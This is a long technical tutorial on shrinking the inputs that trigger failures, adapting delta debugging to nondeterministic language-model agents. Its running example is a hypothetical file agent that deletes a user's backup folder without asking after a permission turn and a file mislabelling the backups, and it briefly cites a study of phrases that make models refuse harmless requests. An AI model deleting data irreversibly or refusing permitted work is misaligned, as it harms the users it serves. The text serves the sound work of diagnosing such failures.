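# Minimising the inputs that trigger failures in nondeterministic AI systems

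## What it means to reduce a failing input

Input minimisation automatically shortens a failing input while preserving the failure. A program repeatedly removes part of the input, reruns the faulty system on the rest, and keeps the shorter version if the system still fails. Software engineers have used this method for more than twenty years to shorten bug reports. Researchers now apply it to language models and to agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions such as reading or deleting a file. The input behind an agent's unsafe action may run to thousands of lines of instructions, conversation and tool output, most of which did not contribute to the action. Minimisation is harder for agents than for most ordinary programs because the same input causes the failure on some runs and not on others.

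The classic case is a crash in Mozilla, the open-source web browser behind Netscape 6. A user reported that the browser crashed after they opened the project's bug-search page, printed it to a file with changed margins, then printed it again. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, recorded a session of 95 user actions, such as pointer movements, key presses and mouse clicks, that reproduced the crash. Their program replayed smaller and smaller selections of these actions and kept a selection whenever Mozilla still crashed. After 82 runs, three actions remained: pressing P while holding Alt, pressing the mouse button on Print, and releasing it. The margins and the file name had nothing to do with the crash. The program then reduced the web page, and 57 more runs cut its 896 lines of HTML to one, which defines a selection menu. The 139 runs took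 35 minutes on a 500 MHz PC. A further search through the characters of that line left only the tag `<SELECT>`.

A programmer can act on a short report such as "Printing a selection menu crashes the browser." In July 1999 the Mozilla project had more than 370 open reports that nobody had simplified, and it offered rewards to volunteers who would simplify them by hand. Short inputs also expose duplicates. According to *Reducing Failure-Inducing Inputs*, a chapter of the online software-testing textbook The Fuzzing Book, reports that shrink to the same few characters very probably describe one fault, and one repair will close them all. A reduced input also makes a good regression test, which developers rerun after every change to check that an old fault has not returned. It runs faster than the original and contains little that could break for unrelated reasons.

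### Three meanings of "minimal"

An automatic search needs a test function, which runs the system on a candidate (a reduced input to be tested) and returns one of three outcomes. "Fail" means that the failure occurred, "pass" means that it did not, and "unresolved" means that the run gave no usable answer, as when a compiler rejects a program fragment as invalid before it reaches the code that crashes. "Fail" is the useful outcome for the search, because it shows that the reduced input still triggers the failure. The failure check is the part of the test function that decides whether the failure occurred in a run. For Mozilla, the test function replayed the actions and waited a few seconds, and the failure check was simply whether the browser had crashed.

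Given such a function, Zeller and Hildebrandt distinguish three kinds of smallest input.

The global minimum is the smallest selection of pieces from the original input that still fails. A piece is the smallest unit that the search may remove, such as a line, a character or a user action. Finding the global minimum by testing alone means trying every selection. There are 2^N selections for N pieces, or about 4 × 10^28 for the 95 user actions. *WDD* (2024), a paper on a weighted variant of the search, cites earlier proofs that the problem is NP-complete, so a much faster method is unlikely to exist.

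A local minimum is a failing input with no smaller failing selection inside it, so every part is needed for the failure. A different selection from the original input may also fail and be shorter. Confirming a local minimum of m pieces means testing every selection of them except the empty one and the whole, which takes 2^m − 2 tests, or more than a million for 20 pieces.

A failing input is 1-minimal if it stops failing when any single piece is removed. Practical tools settle for this because checking it takes only one test per remaining piece. However, a 1-minimal input might still be reducible, since removing two pieces together can leave a failing input even when removing either one alone does not.

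### The ddmin algorithm

Trying to remove each of 100,000 lines in turn is slow when whole blocks could go at once. The delta debugging algorithm ddmin removes large blocks first and smaller ones later. Zeller (1999) devised delta debugging to find which of many changes to a program had broken it, and ddmin applies the same idea to inputs. It starts with an input known to fail, cuts it into two blocks, and proceeds as follows.

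1. Test each block on its own. If one fails, make it the current input, cut it into two blocks and start again.
2. If no block fails alone, test each complement, meaning the current input without one block. If a complement fails, make it the current input, keep the remaining blocks as they are, and go back to step 1.
3. If no complement fails either, double the number of blocks, up to one block for each piece, and go back to step 1.
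4. If every block is already a single piece and no complement fails, stop.

Testing both small blocks and large complements compensates for the weakness of each. If a block fails on its own, most of the input can be discarded at once, but a small block is unlikely to contain everything needed to trigger the failure. A complement is more likely to fail because it differs less from the current input, but keeping it removes less.

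The stopping rule guarantees that the result is 1-minimal. Once the blocks are single pieces, testing every complement means removing each piece in turn, so the search stops only if every such removal makes the failure disappear. The proof holds for any failure structure, but it assumes that every verdict is correct.

The number of tests ddmin needs varies enormously. If a single piece causes the failure and every candidate that contains it fails, ddmin behaves like a binary search and needs at most 2·log₂(N) tests. The worst case has two phases. In the first, every test is unresolved until the blocks have shrunk to single pieces, which takes 2N + N + N/2 + …, or 4N tests. In the second, only the last complement fails in each round, so the search tests all the remaining pieces and their complements to remove one piece. That adds 2(N−1) + 2(N−2) + … + 2, or N² − N tests, for a total of N²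 + 3N. For the 896 lines of the Mozilla page, these bounds are about 20 tests and 805,504 tests, and the actual search took 57.

How close a search comes to its best case depends mostly on how much of the input survives. In simulations reported in *Adaptive delta debugging* (2017), a blog post on the algorithm, removing pieces one by one took fewer tests than delta debugging when the final input was more than about 10 to 15 per cent of the original. Zeller and Hildebrandt's figures agree fairly well. They reduced a 755-character program that crashed GCC, a C compiler, to 77 characters, just over 10 per cent, and needed about 730 tests, hardly fewer than one per character. Much of the testing can also come at the very end. In a search that started with a million random characters that crashed the Unix tool Flex, 494 tests reduced the input to 2,122 characters, but removing one more character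 took over 10,000 further tests.

The same paper describes dd, a related algorithm that needs fewer tests than ddmin. It keeps two inputs, one that fails and one that passes, and narrows the difference between them by shrinking the first and adding to the second. On the GCC crash, dd needed 59 tests and ended with a difference of two characters. The algorithm gives the programmer one relevant difference, which makes sense only alongside the long text that both inputs share, whereas ddmin produces a short failing input that can be understood on its own.

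### A file agent that deletes the backups

Suppose a user asks a file agent to free up storage, and the agent deletes the backup folder. The search keeps the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's request fixed. It can remove any of the eight remaining pieces of the input, each of which is an earlier conversation turn or a tool output. Piece 3 is a turn in which the user told the agent it did not need to ask before deleting. Piece 6 is a tool output, a file that describes the backups as temporary. The other six pieces are about other things.

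Suppose for now that the agent is deterministic and deletes the folder exactly when pieces 3 and 6 are both present. Without piece 3, it asks the user first. If piece 6 is missing, it has no reason to treat the backups as disposable, so it frees up space elsewhere. The table shows how ddmin reduces the eight pieces, and omits tests whose verdicts the search already has.

| Current input | Blocks | New tests, in order | Outcome | Tests so far |
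|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 2 | {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} | both pass: use smaller blocks | 2 |
| 1–8 | 4 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8}, {3,4,5,6,7,8} | the last fails: drop 1 and 2 | 7 |
| 3–8 | 3 | {3,4,7,8}, {3,4,5,6} | the last fails: drop 7 and 8 | 9 |
| 3–6 | 2 | none | both halves have passed: use smaller blocks | 9 |
| 3–6 | 4 | {3}, {4}, {5}, {6}, {4,5,6}, {3,5,6} | the last fails: drop 4 | 15 |
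| 3, 5, 6 | 3 | {3,6} | fails: drop 5 | 16 |
| 3, 6 | 2 | none | {3} and {6} have passed: stop | 16 |

A plain binary search would have got stuck in the first row because the two pieces needed for the failure lie in different halves. ddmin gets past this point by testing complements. The search uses 28 verdicts, but 12 repeat earlier ones, so there are only 16 distinct tests. Reusing verdicts is an addition to the algorithm. *Practical Improvements to the Minimizing Delta Debugging Algorithm* notes that the definition of ddmin leaves this to the test function.

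Sixteen tests is a lot for eight pieces. Removing the pieces one at a time, then checking the two survivors again, takes ten. The version of ddmin in The Fuzzing Book, which tests only complements, takes twelve. A quarter of the input survives here, which is well above the break-even range, and eight pieces are too few for removing large blocks to save many tests. On the Mozilla page, where one line in 896 survived, ddmin took 57 tests, while a single pass over the lines would have taken 896.

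The answer {3, 6} is still informative, because neither piece leads to the deletion alone and a reviewer who read the permission and the mislabelled file separately might clear both. But it may be incomplete. If a second file among the eight pieces had also called the backups temporary, ddmin would have kept one of the two files and dropped the other without reporting it. This happened with Mozilla, where the original page contained several selection menus and the search returned one of them.

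### What the search takes for granted

The walk-through relied on four assumptions, and the guarantee of 1-minimality does not need all of them.

Delta debugging treats the result of a single run as final. The Fuzzing Book recommends it when the test is deterministic and fast enough to repeat many times. Ordinary software is not always deterministic. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed random characters to six Unix utilities and got 42 crashes. Two of these, both in a program that converts units, did not recur reliably, and they give no ddmin result for either. Determinism is especially important when verdicts are reused, because a wrong verdict is repeated every time the search returns to the same input. The final row of the table relies entirely on two verdicts from earlier rows.

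The failure is also recognisable. A backup folder is either there or gone after the run, and a crash announces itself.

When pieces of an input cannot be removed independently of one another, tests come back unresolved and the search slows down or stalls. The Fuzzing Book demonstrates this by running ddmin on an 11-character arithmetic expression, using a program that accepts only well-formed expressions. Every removal breaks the grammar, so the search returns all 11 characters. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes a milder case. One of 8,721 textual changes to the debugger GDB had introduced a fault, but most combinations of changes did not produce a working program, and the search took 470 tests. Grouping the changes by file and directory cut this to 289 tests, and grouping them by function cut it to 97.

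Monotonicity is the assumption that adding pieces to a failing input never stops it failing. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020), which covers a related search method, defines it more generally. A property is monotone if, whenever it holds for a set, it also holds for every larger set that contains it. So if a candidate passes, every part of it passes too, and the search can skip those parts. This reduces the file-agent search from 16 runs of the agent to 8. Cleve and Zeller point out that with this rule, the number of tests ddmin needs grows at most linearly with the size of the input, as long as no test is unresolved.

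Monotonicity also makes every 1-minimal input locally minimal. If a 1-minimal input contained a smaller failing selection, that selection would lack at least one piece, p. By monotonicity, adding back every missing piece except p would give an input that still fails. But that input is the 1-minimal input without p, which by definition does not fail, so no such selection exists. *SkillReducer* (2026), which shortens the descriptions agents use to choose among their skills with ddmin, assumes a monotone test and accordingly describes its result as having no smaller working subset.

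Without monotonicity, a 1-minimal input may not be a local minimum, because a smaller part of it may still fail. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) gives the example of having an odd number of elements, which is not a monotone property. If a failure occurs exactly when the number of pieces is odd, an input of three pieces is 1-minimal, because removing any one leaves two, yet each piece fails by itself. This also happens in practice. In *Evaluation of the fixed‐point iteration of minimizing delta debugging*, Vince and Kiss reran ddmin on its own output until it could remove nothing more, and the inputs shrank by a further 48.08 per cent on average. Since ddmin's output is already 1-minimal, any further shrinkage means that it was not a local minimum.

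Zeller and Hildebrandt also show how a violation of monotonicity can mislead ddmin. In their example, a program fails whenever an HTML tag is left unclosed, and the input is `<A></A><B>`. The unclosed `<B>` causes the failure, but ddmin might test `<A>` without `</A>`, see a failure, and return `<A>`, which was harmless in the original input. Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, therefore treat monotonicity as a matter of degree. Their tool counts how often past tests were consistent with monotonicity and uses that count to set the probability of skipping a test. It cut processing time by 59.2 per cent compared with CHISEL, an established reduction tool.

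Researchers have still applied ddmin to language models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses delta debugging to cut down the worked examples in a prompt, and *DDOR* (2026) uses it to find the phrase that makes a model refuse a harmless request. *TRIM* (2026) applies minimisation to the work of coding agents. One of its two variants repeats the search until it can remove nothing more, to guarantee 1-minimality.

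All four assumptions are less reliable for an AI agent, though not equally so. Some pieces can't be removed independently, because a tool output belongs to the call that requested it. A deleted folder is still easy to recognise, but other unsafe actions need a judge, and a shortened input may lead to the same deletion for a different reason. Monotonicity fails when the input contains something that restrains the agent. For example, a ninth piece in which the user asked the agent to keep all backups would stop the deletion even with pieces 3 and 6 present.

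Nondeterminism most seriously undermines the assumption that one run settles a test. On each input, an agent has a failure probability, which is the share of runs that would contain the unsafe action if the input were run indefinitely. A single run gives only one random outcome with that probability. If {3, 6} leads to the deletion in six runs out of ten, the sixteenth test in the table has a four-in-ten chance of passing. If it passes, ddmin puts piece 5 back. The test of {3, 5} then passes as well, and ddmin returns {3, 5, 6} as a 1-minimal input, even though piece 5 has nothing to do with the backups.

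## Why a failure does not recur, and what can be recorded or fixed

The file agent at the end of the last section deleted the backups in six out of ten runs with the same input. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a developer who sees such a failure may be unable to tell whether it comes from a defect, random sampling, the state of the environment, or a mixture of these. They add that current testing frameworks give little help with logging or replaying the random parts of a run. Developers have to separate these causes before minimising the input, because they can switch some of them off but can only record or average over others.

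### Token sampling

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z_i/T).

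Suppose the file agent's behaviour depends on a single token. At temperature 1, the token that leads to deletion has a probability of 0.6, and the token that leads to a question for the user has a probability of 0.4. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the agent deletes the backups every time.

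Setting the temperature to zero changes the failure under investigation, even if it is an easy way to get the deterministic agent that ddmin needs. An input that leads to deletion in four runs out of ten at temperature 1 might never do so at temperature zero, and ddmin would then have no failing input to start from.

The alternative is to keep the temperature and fix the seed, a number that determines which random draws the software makes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how this works in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. The sampler uses a hash function to turn the seed into noise, adds the noise to each token's score, and takes the token with the highest total. Because the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this procedure picks each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling. The same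 input and seed always give the same token, as long as the scores don't change.

### Numerical differences at temperature zero

The scores do not always stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports the best-known measurement. The company gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same one-line request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 runs gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

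The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and the fastest split depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server is processing together. Other people's requests therefore change the last digits of the model's token scores. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher.

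A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs, but no user controls what everyone else sends. Many engineers had instead blamed the variation on processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gives identical bits every time.

If one token differs between runs, everything after it can change. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B and then again under load, with outputs of 512 tokens. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most then differed again almost at once. An agent's run has many more places where a first difference can occur, since Huo and colleagues report that trajectories for coding tasks often exceed 40 steps.

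Different text does not always mean a different outcome. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used SGLang to serve 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, always at temperature zero. The text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16, or 2.5 and 1.2 per cent of all the problems. A failure check that only tests whether the backup folder still exists is more like comparing final answers than comparing texts. Outcomes may change more often for agents, though, because differently worded solutions to a mathematics problem tend to converge on the one right answer, and nothing similar leads an agent back to deleting a folder once it has asked the user a question instead.

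Engineers can remove the effect with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that does one operation on the GPU, and a batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's completions were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 55 seconds, or to 42 after the company improved one kernel. LMSYS then reduced the average slowdown in SGLang to 34.35 per cent, but still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging. Gond and colleagues showed that making one request deterministic can slow the server for everyone who shares it. When one request out of eleven needed deterministic output, total throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415.

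Several groups have since looked for methods with less overhead. Gond and colleagues generate tokens at full speed, recompute them in blocks of fixed size, and go back to the last matching token when the results differ. More than half of their requests needed no correction. *MarginGate* (2026) runs this check only when the top candidates for a token have close scores. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) keep most of the ordinary kernels and instead hold the batch shape constant. In *BlockLock*'s tests, its method added 5.4 to 6.9 per cent to latency, while the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another open-source serving program, more than doubled it.

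Xin and colleagues fix only the few batch-dependent values that the software reads when it chooses a kernel. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times the ordinary time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM. The largest gaps came from servers whose queues kept growing. Xin and colleagues reran two of these cases at loads that each system could sustain, and the built-in modes still took at least twice as long as their system.

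None of this carries over from one installation to another. Xin and colleagues guarantee bitwise identical results only for the same model, hardware, software version and settings. They also show that ordinary serving can give different results depending on how much of a prompt the server has cached. This is a problem for minimisation because successive candidates share long stretches of text, and on a candidate's second run the server may reuse cached results that it had to compute on the first.

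### Updates, tools, clocks and other agents

A provider can change the system behind a model without changing the model's name. In 2023 OpenAI added a field called system_fingerprint to its responses. According to OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, its value changes whenever the company updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which "may happen a few times a year". If an update happens during a search that runs for several days, the early and late verdicts describe different systems. Reusing stored verdicts hides this change. A developer can log the fingerprint with each verdict, if the provider supplies one, and periodically rerun the original input to check whether it still fails about as often.

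The agent's own actions also change what it finds on the next run. If the first run deletes the backups and nobody restores them, the second run has nothing to delete and passes.

In other cases, the failure depends on a condition in the environment that repeating the input does not recreate. Clause and Orso's 2007 paper, *A Technique for Enabling and Supporting Debugging of Field Failures*, describes a crash in the e-mail program Pine that occurred only if the address book held two entries with the same nickname. Pine did not let users create such entries, so someone had to edit the file with another program, and replaying the user's key presses in Pine alone could not reproduce the crash. For an agent, the condition might be a web page that has since changed or a file that a colleague has edited.

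Clocks cause variation because an agent may read the date in its system prompt, the age of a file, or a timeout error from a tool. An agent instructed to delete anything older than 90 days will treat the same folder differently next week. Clause and Orso's tool minimises timing as well as other inputs. It first cuts the periods when the program was waiting for input that did not come, then checks that the program still crashes. If the program no longer crashes, the tool stops and keeps the original recording.

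When several agents work on the same files, the outcome can depend on which acts first. One agent may move the backups to another disk just before a second agent looks for something to delete, or just after. The order can vary between runs with server load and the length of the text each agent generates. To reproduce such a run, a developer needs a log of the order in which messages and tool calls arrived, and a replay program that enforces it. Clause and Orso left these events out of their tool and acknowledged that this could prevent exact replay in some cases. When a search runs many candidates in parallel to save time, the candidates may also share a batch and alter one another's rounding.

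### What a user can fix

Most of what surrounds the model is within reach of any developer. The differences lie in the model itself.

| Source of variation | User of a hosted model | Someone who runs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Can set the temperature if the model accepts it; a seed is best effort, where it exists | Can set both |
| Batch effects | No control | Can switch on a batch-invariant mode |
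| Model and software updates | Can log version information and rerun the original input | Can freeze weights, software and hardware |
| Tools, files and clocks | Can record, restore or simulate them | The same |
| Order of agents' actions | Can log and enforce it | The same |

Setting a seed on a hosted model never guaranteed identical outputs. In its 2023 guide, OpenAI promised a "best effort" and expected outputs to be mostly identical when the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all matched. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, a guide to the same parameters on its own cloud service, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then, and that it increases with the maximum output length. This fits what Gond and colleagues measured, because a longer text has more places where a token can flip.

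In 2026 even this option is doubtful for new work. Developers report in two OpenAI forum threads, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* and *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API*, that the newer Responses API accepts no seed. One developer adds that the older Chat Completions API still has the parameter but marks it as deprecated. OpenAI serves recent models such as GPT-6.2 Astra through both interfaces, according to its list of API changes. OpenAI also warns in its API reference that the available settings differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. A developer therefore has to check which settings a model accepts before planning a search around its temperature or seed.

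Someone who runs the weights has much firmer control over whether an output recurs. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode, turned on with one environment variable, in which a request with a fixed seed gives the same output at a temperature of 0.7 whatever else is in the batch. The mode is still in beta as of November 2026. Its developers have verified it on several dozen models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. It now runs on more NVIDIA chips than vLLM's earlier documentation listed, and on some AMD and Intel hardware.

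The mode is still worth testing on one's own machines. In a student report, *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) found that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant with vLLM's first version of the code. Xin and colleagues later ran more than 20 checks on two larger models, and vLLM passed. They also found that in SGLang's deterministic mode, outputs with a fixed seed changed whenever another request in the batch used a different sampling method, such as temperature zero. Every run in a search should therefore use the same sampling method.

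### Three ways to replay an agent

To record an agent, a developer logs every message to and from the model, every tool call and every tool output, in order. This takes little code. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes a debugger for coding agents that hooks into the agent before and after each model query and tool call. Connecting it to three existing agents meant editing 39 to 42 lines in each. A study that Hutter and Pradel cite found averages between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens per run, which is long for a human reader but only a few megabytes of text. The files, databases and services that the tools act on are much harder to capture.

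A developer can then feed back different parts of the recording.

| Mode | Taken from the recording | Run afresh | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Model responses and tool outputs | Only the agent's own program code | Nothing new: it repeats one run |
| Tool replay | Tool outputs | The model | How often the model fails given the same tool outputs |
| Environment restore | The starting state | The model and the tools | How often the whole system fails from that state |

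Full replay works well for investigating a single incident. A developer can step through the run, find mistakes in the program that connects the model to its tools, or test a new failure check on a run known to contain the unsafe action. Clause and Orso used full replay to reproduce all 20 of their recorded Pine crashes.

Replaying recorded responses cannot test a shortened input, because those responses were made to the original input. If a search used them anyway, the recorded deletion would recur no matter what the search had removed from the input. Every candidate would appear to trigger the failure, and ddmin would reduce the input to one arbitrary piece.

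In tool replay, the model receives the candidate and generates new responses, while the replay program answers its tool calls from the log. No real folder is deleted, and any variation comes from the model because the tool outputs stay the same. Environment restore returns the files and services to their starting state and runs the tools for real. It is slower but includes variation that tool replay leaves out. If, over many runs, the file agent deleted the backups 60 per cent of the time under tool replay but only 20 per cent after a restore, the recorded tool outputs would be unusually likely to lead to deletion. Both modes can also start from a prefix instead of the beginning, which helps find the turn at which a failure became likely.

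### A tool call with no recorded output

Tool replay works only if the model makes calls that are in the log. Suppose the file agent in the recorded run listed the contents of the disk, found that the backups took up the most space, and deleted them. The log holds two tool outputs, the listing and the confirmation of the deletion. The search then removes the irrelevant piece 5. This time the agent looks in the downloads folder before turning to the backups, and the log has no output for that call.

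If the replay program ends the run and reports "unresolved", ddmin treats the candidate as one that did not fail and keeps piece 5. If it returns an error, the agent might ask the user for help, or it might go straight to the backups because they are the only large folder it can see. If it returns an empty listing, that listing is false and gives the agent one more reason to delete the backups.

Clause and Orso met the same difficulty with ordinary software. They write that events in a detailed log depend on one another so closely that removing one often makes the rest unusable. For shortened inputs, their tool therefore discards the log and supplies the program's input from a stored copy of its files and keystrokes. When the program reads a key press, it gets the next one that remains, even if it didn't read one at that point in the original run. This reduced the keyboard input for the Pine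 crashes from about 300 characters to 16 on average, and the files from 32 to three. Minimising the input took no longer than 75 minutes for any crash.

A gap in the recording can make an irrelevant input look like a cause. One of the few lines left in Pine's configuration file after minimisation recorded that the user had opened Pine before. Without it, Pine displayed a welcome page and waited for a key press that none of the recordings contained, so it never reached the crash. The line therefore survived even though it had nothing to do with the fault. Part of an agent's input can survive minimisation for the same reason, and a reader would naturally take it for a cause.

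In each case, the remedy is to give the agent something that can answer unrecorded calls. Developers have three main options, and each distorts the failure probability differently.

A live sandbox, an isolated machine with working tools, can answer any call those tools support, but its contents differ from the original machine's. If its disk is half empty, the agent may see no need to free much space, and the failure becomes rarer for a reason unrelated to the removed piece. The sandbox also carries over changes from one run to the next unless something resets it.

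Snapshot restore provides that reset. The developer saves the state of the original machine and restores it before every run. How well this works depends on what the snapshot includes. Clause and Orso's tool copies a file when the program first uses it, which saves space but leaves out every file that the recorded run never touched. In the example, the downloads folder would be missing again. A snapshot of the whole disk would include it, but not web pages or other companies' services. Hutter and Pradel's debugger saves successive versions of the code that an agent edits, which would not cover a database elsewhere on the machine. The developer also has to decide whether to reset the clock. If it keeps running, the files are older in each run, and if the developer sets it back, outside services may reject the agent's requests as out of date.

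A simulated tool is a program, or another language model, that makes up a plausible output for any call. It is safe, but an invented detail can decide the verdict. For example, if a made-up listing shows a second copy of the backups on another disk, deleting the first copy looks harmless. A language model in this role also adds its own random variation and may contradict its earlier outputs. Huo and colleagues want simulated tools to also reproduce how a tool's description affects the agent's reasoning.

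A developer can combine recorded outputs with a restored snapshot, using the recorded outputs while the agent's calls match the recording and switching to the snapshot at the first call that doesn't. The switch has to be permanent for the rest of that run, and the snapshot has to reflect any changes the agent has already made. Otherwise the agent might delete something and then receive a listing that still includes it. Counting how many runs of each candidate depart from the recording also helps. If removing a piece sharply increases that number, the verdict may depend more on the substitute tools than on the piece.

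### One recorded run or a failure probability

Someone investigating an incident wants to reproduce the recorded run exactly, and each source of variation they can fix brings them closer. Minimisation instead requires each candidate's failure probability, averaged over everything that varies in normal use, including the random draws, the state of the disk and the date. Fixing one of these can change that probability. For example, tests run from a snapshot of a nearly full disk measure the failure probability for nearly full disks, which may be much higher than the average across all users.

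Removing batch effects looks fairly safe. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, individual answers changed with the load, but accuracy under ordinary serving and under the deterministic modes differed by less than one percentage point for both models. The experiment covered only one mathematics test at temperature zero, so the result is encouraging for agents but not conclusive.

Fixing the seed has a much larger effect, as SGLang's method of adding noise to the scores shows. In the single-token example at temperature 1, the score for deleting exceeds the score for asking by 0.41, which gives a failure probability of 0.60. For a given seed, let d be the noise added to "ask" minus the noise added to "delete". The agent deletes the backups exactly when the score for deleting exceeds the score for asking by more than d.

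Suppose the seed gives d = 0.35, and removing the irrelevant piece 5 happens to lower the difference in scores from 0.41 to 0.30. The original input fails and the candidate passes, so ddmin keeps piece 5, even though removing it hardly changes the failure probability, from 0.60 to 0.57. Repeating the test with the same seed gives the same verdict every time.

Another seed gives d = −2. Removing piece 3, the user's permission to delete without asking, lowers the difference in scores to −1 and the failure probability to 0.27. With this seed the agent still deletes the backups, since −1 is greater than −2. ddmin therefore drops piece 3 as unnecessary, although removing it makes the failure less than half as likely.

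The example assumes that the same noise applies before and after the removal, but this assumption fails in a long run. A shorter input changes the wording of the early responses, so the noise then falls on different tokens. Each candidate is in effect tested on a single random draw, which the fixed seed repeats every time. The verdicts are therefore consistent and ddmin's guarantee holds, but only for the agent with that seed. The result may not be 1-minimal with any other seed, and users will rarely have the one that the search used.

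A developer who controls the seed can run every candidate input on the same list of seeds, for example 20 of them, and count the failures. This gives an estimate of the failure probability, and anyone with the same installation can reproduce the counts. How many runs are needed to judge a candidate reliably is a statistical question, with or without control of the seed. The final input also needs testing on new seeds, because after hundreds of comparisons on the same 20, the search may have selected an input that fails more often on those seeds than on others.

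## Deciding from repeated runs whether a smaller input still fails

ddmin needs a yes or a no for every candidate, but repeated runs of a nondeterministic agent give only a count of failures. An acceptance rule turns that count into an answer. It fixes how many times the search runs each candidate, and how many of those runs must contain the unsafe action before the candidate replaces the current input. Because the count comes from a sample, the answer is sometimes wrong, and ddmin's proof of 1-minimality assumed that no answer ever is.

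### Ten failures in twenty runs

Suppose the file agent deletes the backups in 60 per cent of runs when pieces 3 and 6 are both present, and in 20 per cent of runs otherwise. The search runs each candidate 20 times and accepts it if at least ten runs fail. If a candidate's failure probability is p, its chance of acceptance is

P(accept) = Σ C(20, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)²⁰⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 10 to 20,

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 20 runs fail. A candidate with both pieces passes about 87 per cent of the time, and a candidate that lacks one of them about 0.3 per cent of the time.

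The table gives the chance of acceptance under four rules. The two-run rule resembles the one in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, where the search keeps a shortened prompt only if the model's output matches the original output, and matches it again on a verification run. If the second run's result differs from the first, the search treats the candidate as unresolved.

| True failure probability | 1 failure in 1 run | 2 in 2 | 10 in 20 | 18 in 20 |
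|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 59% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 87% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 99.9% | 21% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | over 99.9% | 92% |

Adding a second run mostly makes a rule stricter about accepting a smaller input. It takes many more runs before the rule goes from nearly never accepting the input to nearly always accepting it over a fairly narrow range of p, the probability that the input fails on a single run.

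The formula assumes that the runs are independent and share one failure probability. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes tests that meet this condition from tests whose outcome depends on state that changes between runs, such as a backup folder that nobody restored. It recommends running every test from exactly the same state and checking the series of outcomes with the turning point test. This test counts how often a series switches between rising and falling, and compares that count with the number expected by chance. It works poorly on pass/fail verdicts, so it makes more sense to apply it to the failure counts of successive batches.

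The 16-test search for {3, 6} accepted four candidates and rejected twelve. With a single run per test, the chance of correctly accepting all four is 0.6⁴, or 13 per cent, and the chance of correctly rejecting all twelve is 0.8¹², or 7 per cent. The search would therefore follow the table in the first section less than once in a hundred attempts. Under the rule of ten in twenty, the chance of accepting all four rises to 0.87⁴, or about 58 per cent, and the chance of wrongly accepting any of the twelve is about 3 per cent.

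The figure of 0.58 understates the search's reliability, because ddmin often recovers from a wrong rejection. If it wrongly rejects the input without pieces 1 and 2, it goes on to test the input without pieces 7 and 8, and tries to drop 1 and 2 again later. The last step is the only one with no alternative route, so if ddmin wrongly rejects {3, 6} after 20 runs, the search stops at {3, 5, 6}. With all the alternative routes included and wrong acceptances ignored, the search ends at {3, 6} about 86 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than {3, 6} passes its own test.

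Wrongly accepting a candidate does more damage than wrongly rejecting one. Suppose {4, 5, 6} fails ten times in 20 by luck and replaces {3, 4, 5, 6}. The permission in piece 3 is now gone, and ddmin never puts a piece back. Every smaller candidate also fails in 20 per cent of runs, so the search rejects nearly all of them and returns {4, 5, 6}. These three pieces lead to deletion no more often than an input with none of the eight. Losing the failure makes the whole search worthless, while keeping a surplus piece only takes up some of a reader's time. This is a reason to prefer a strict rule when the number of runs is fixed. More runs reduce both errors. A rule of 20 in 40 accepts the 60 per cent candidate about 93 per cent of the time, and the 20 per cent candidate practically never.

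### Absolute bars, relative bars and baselines

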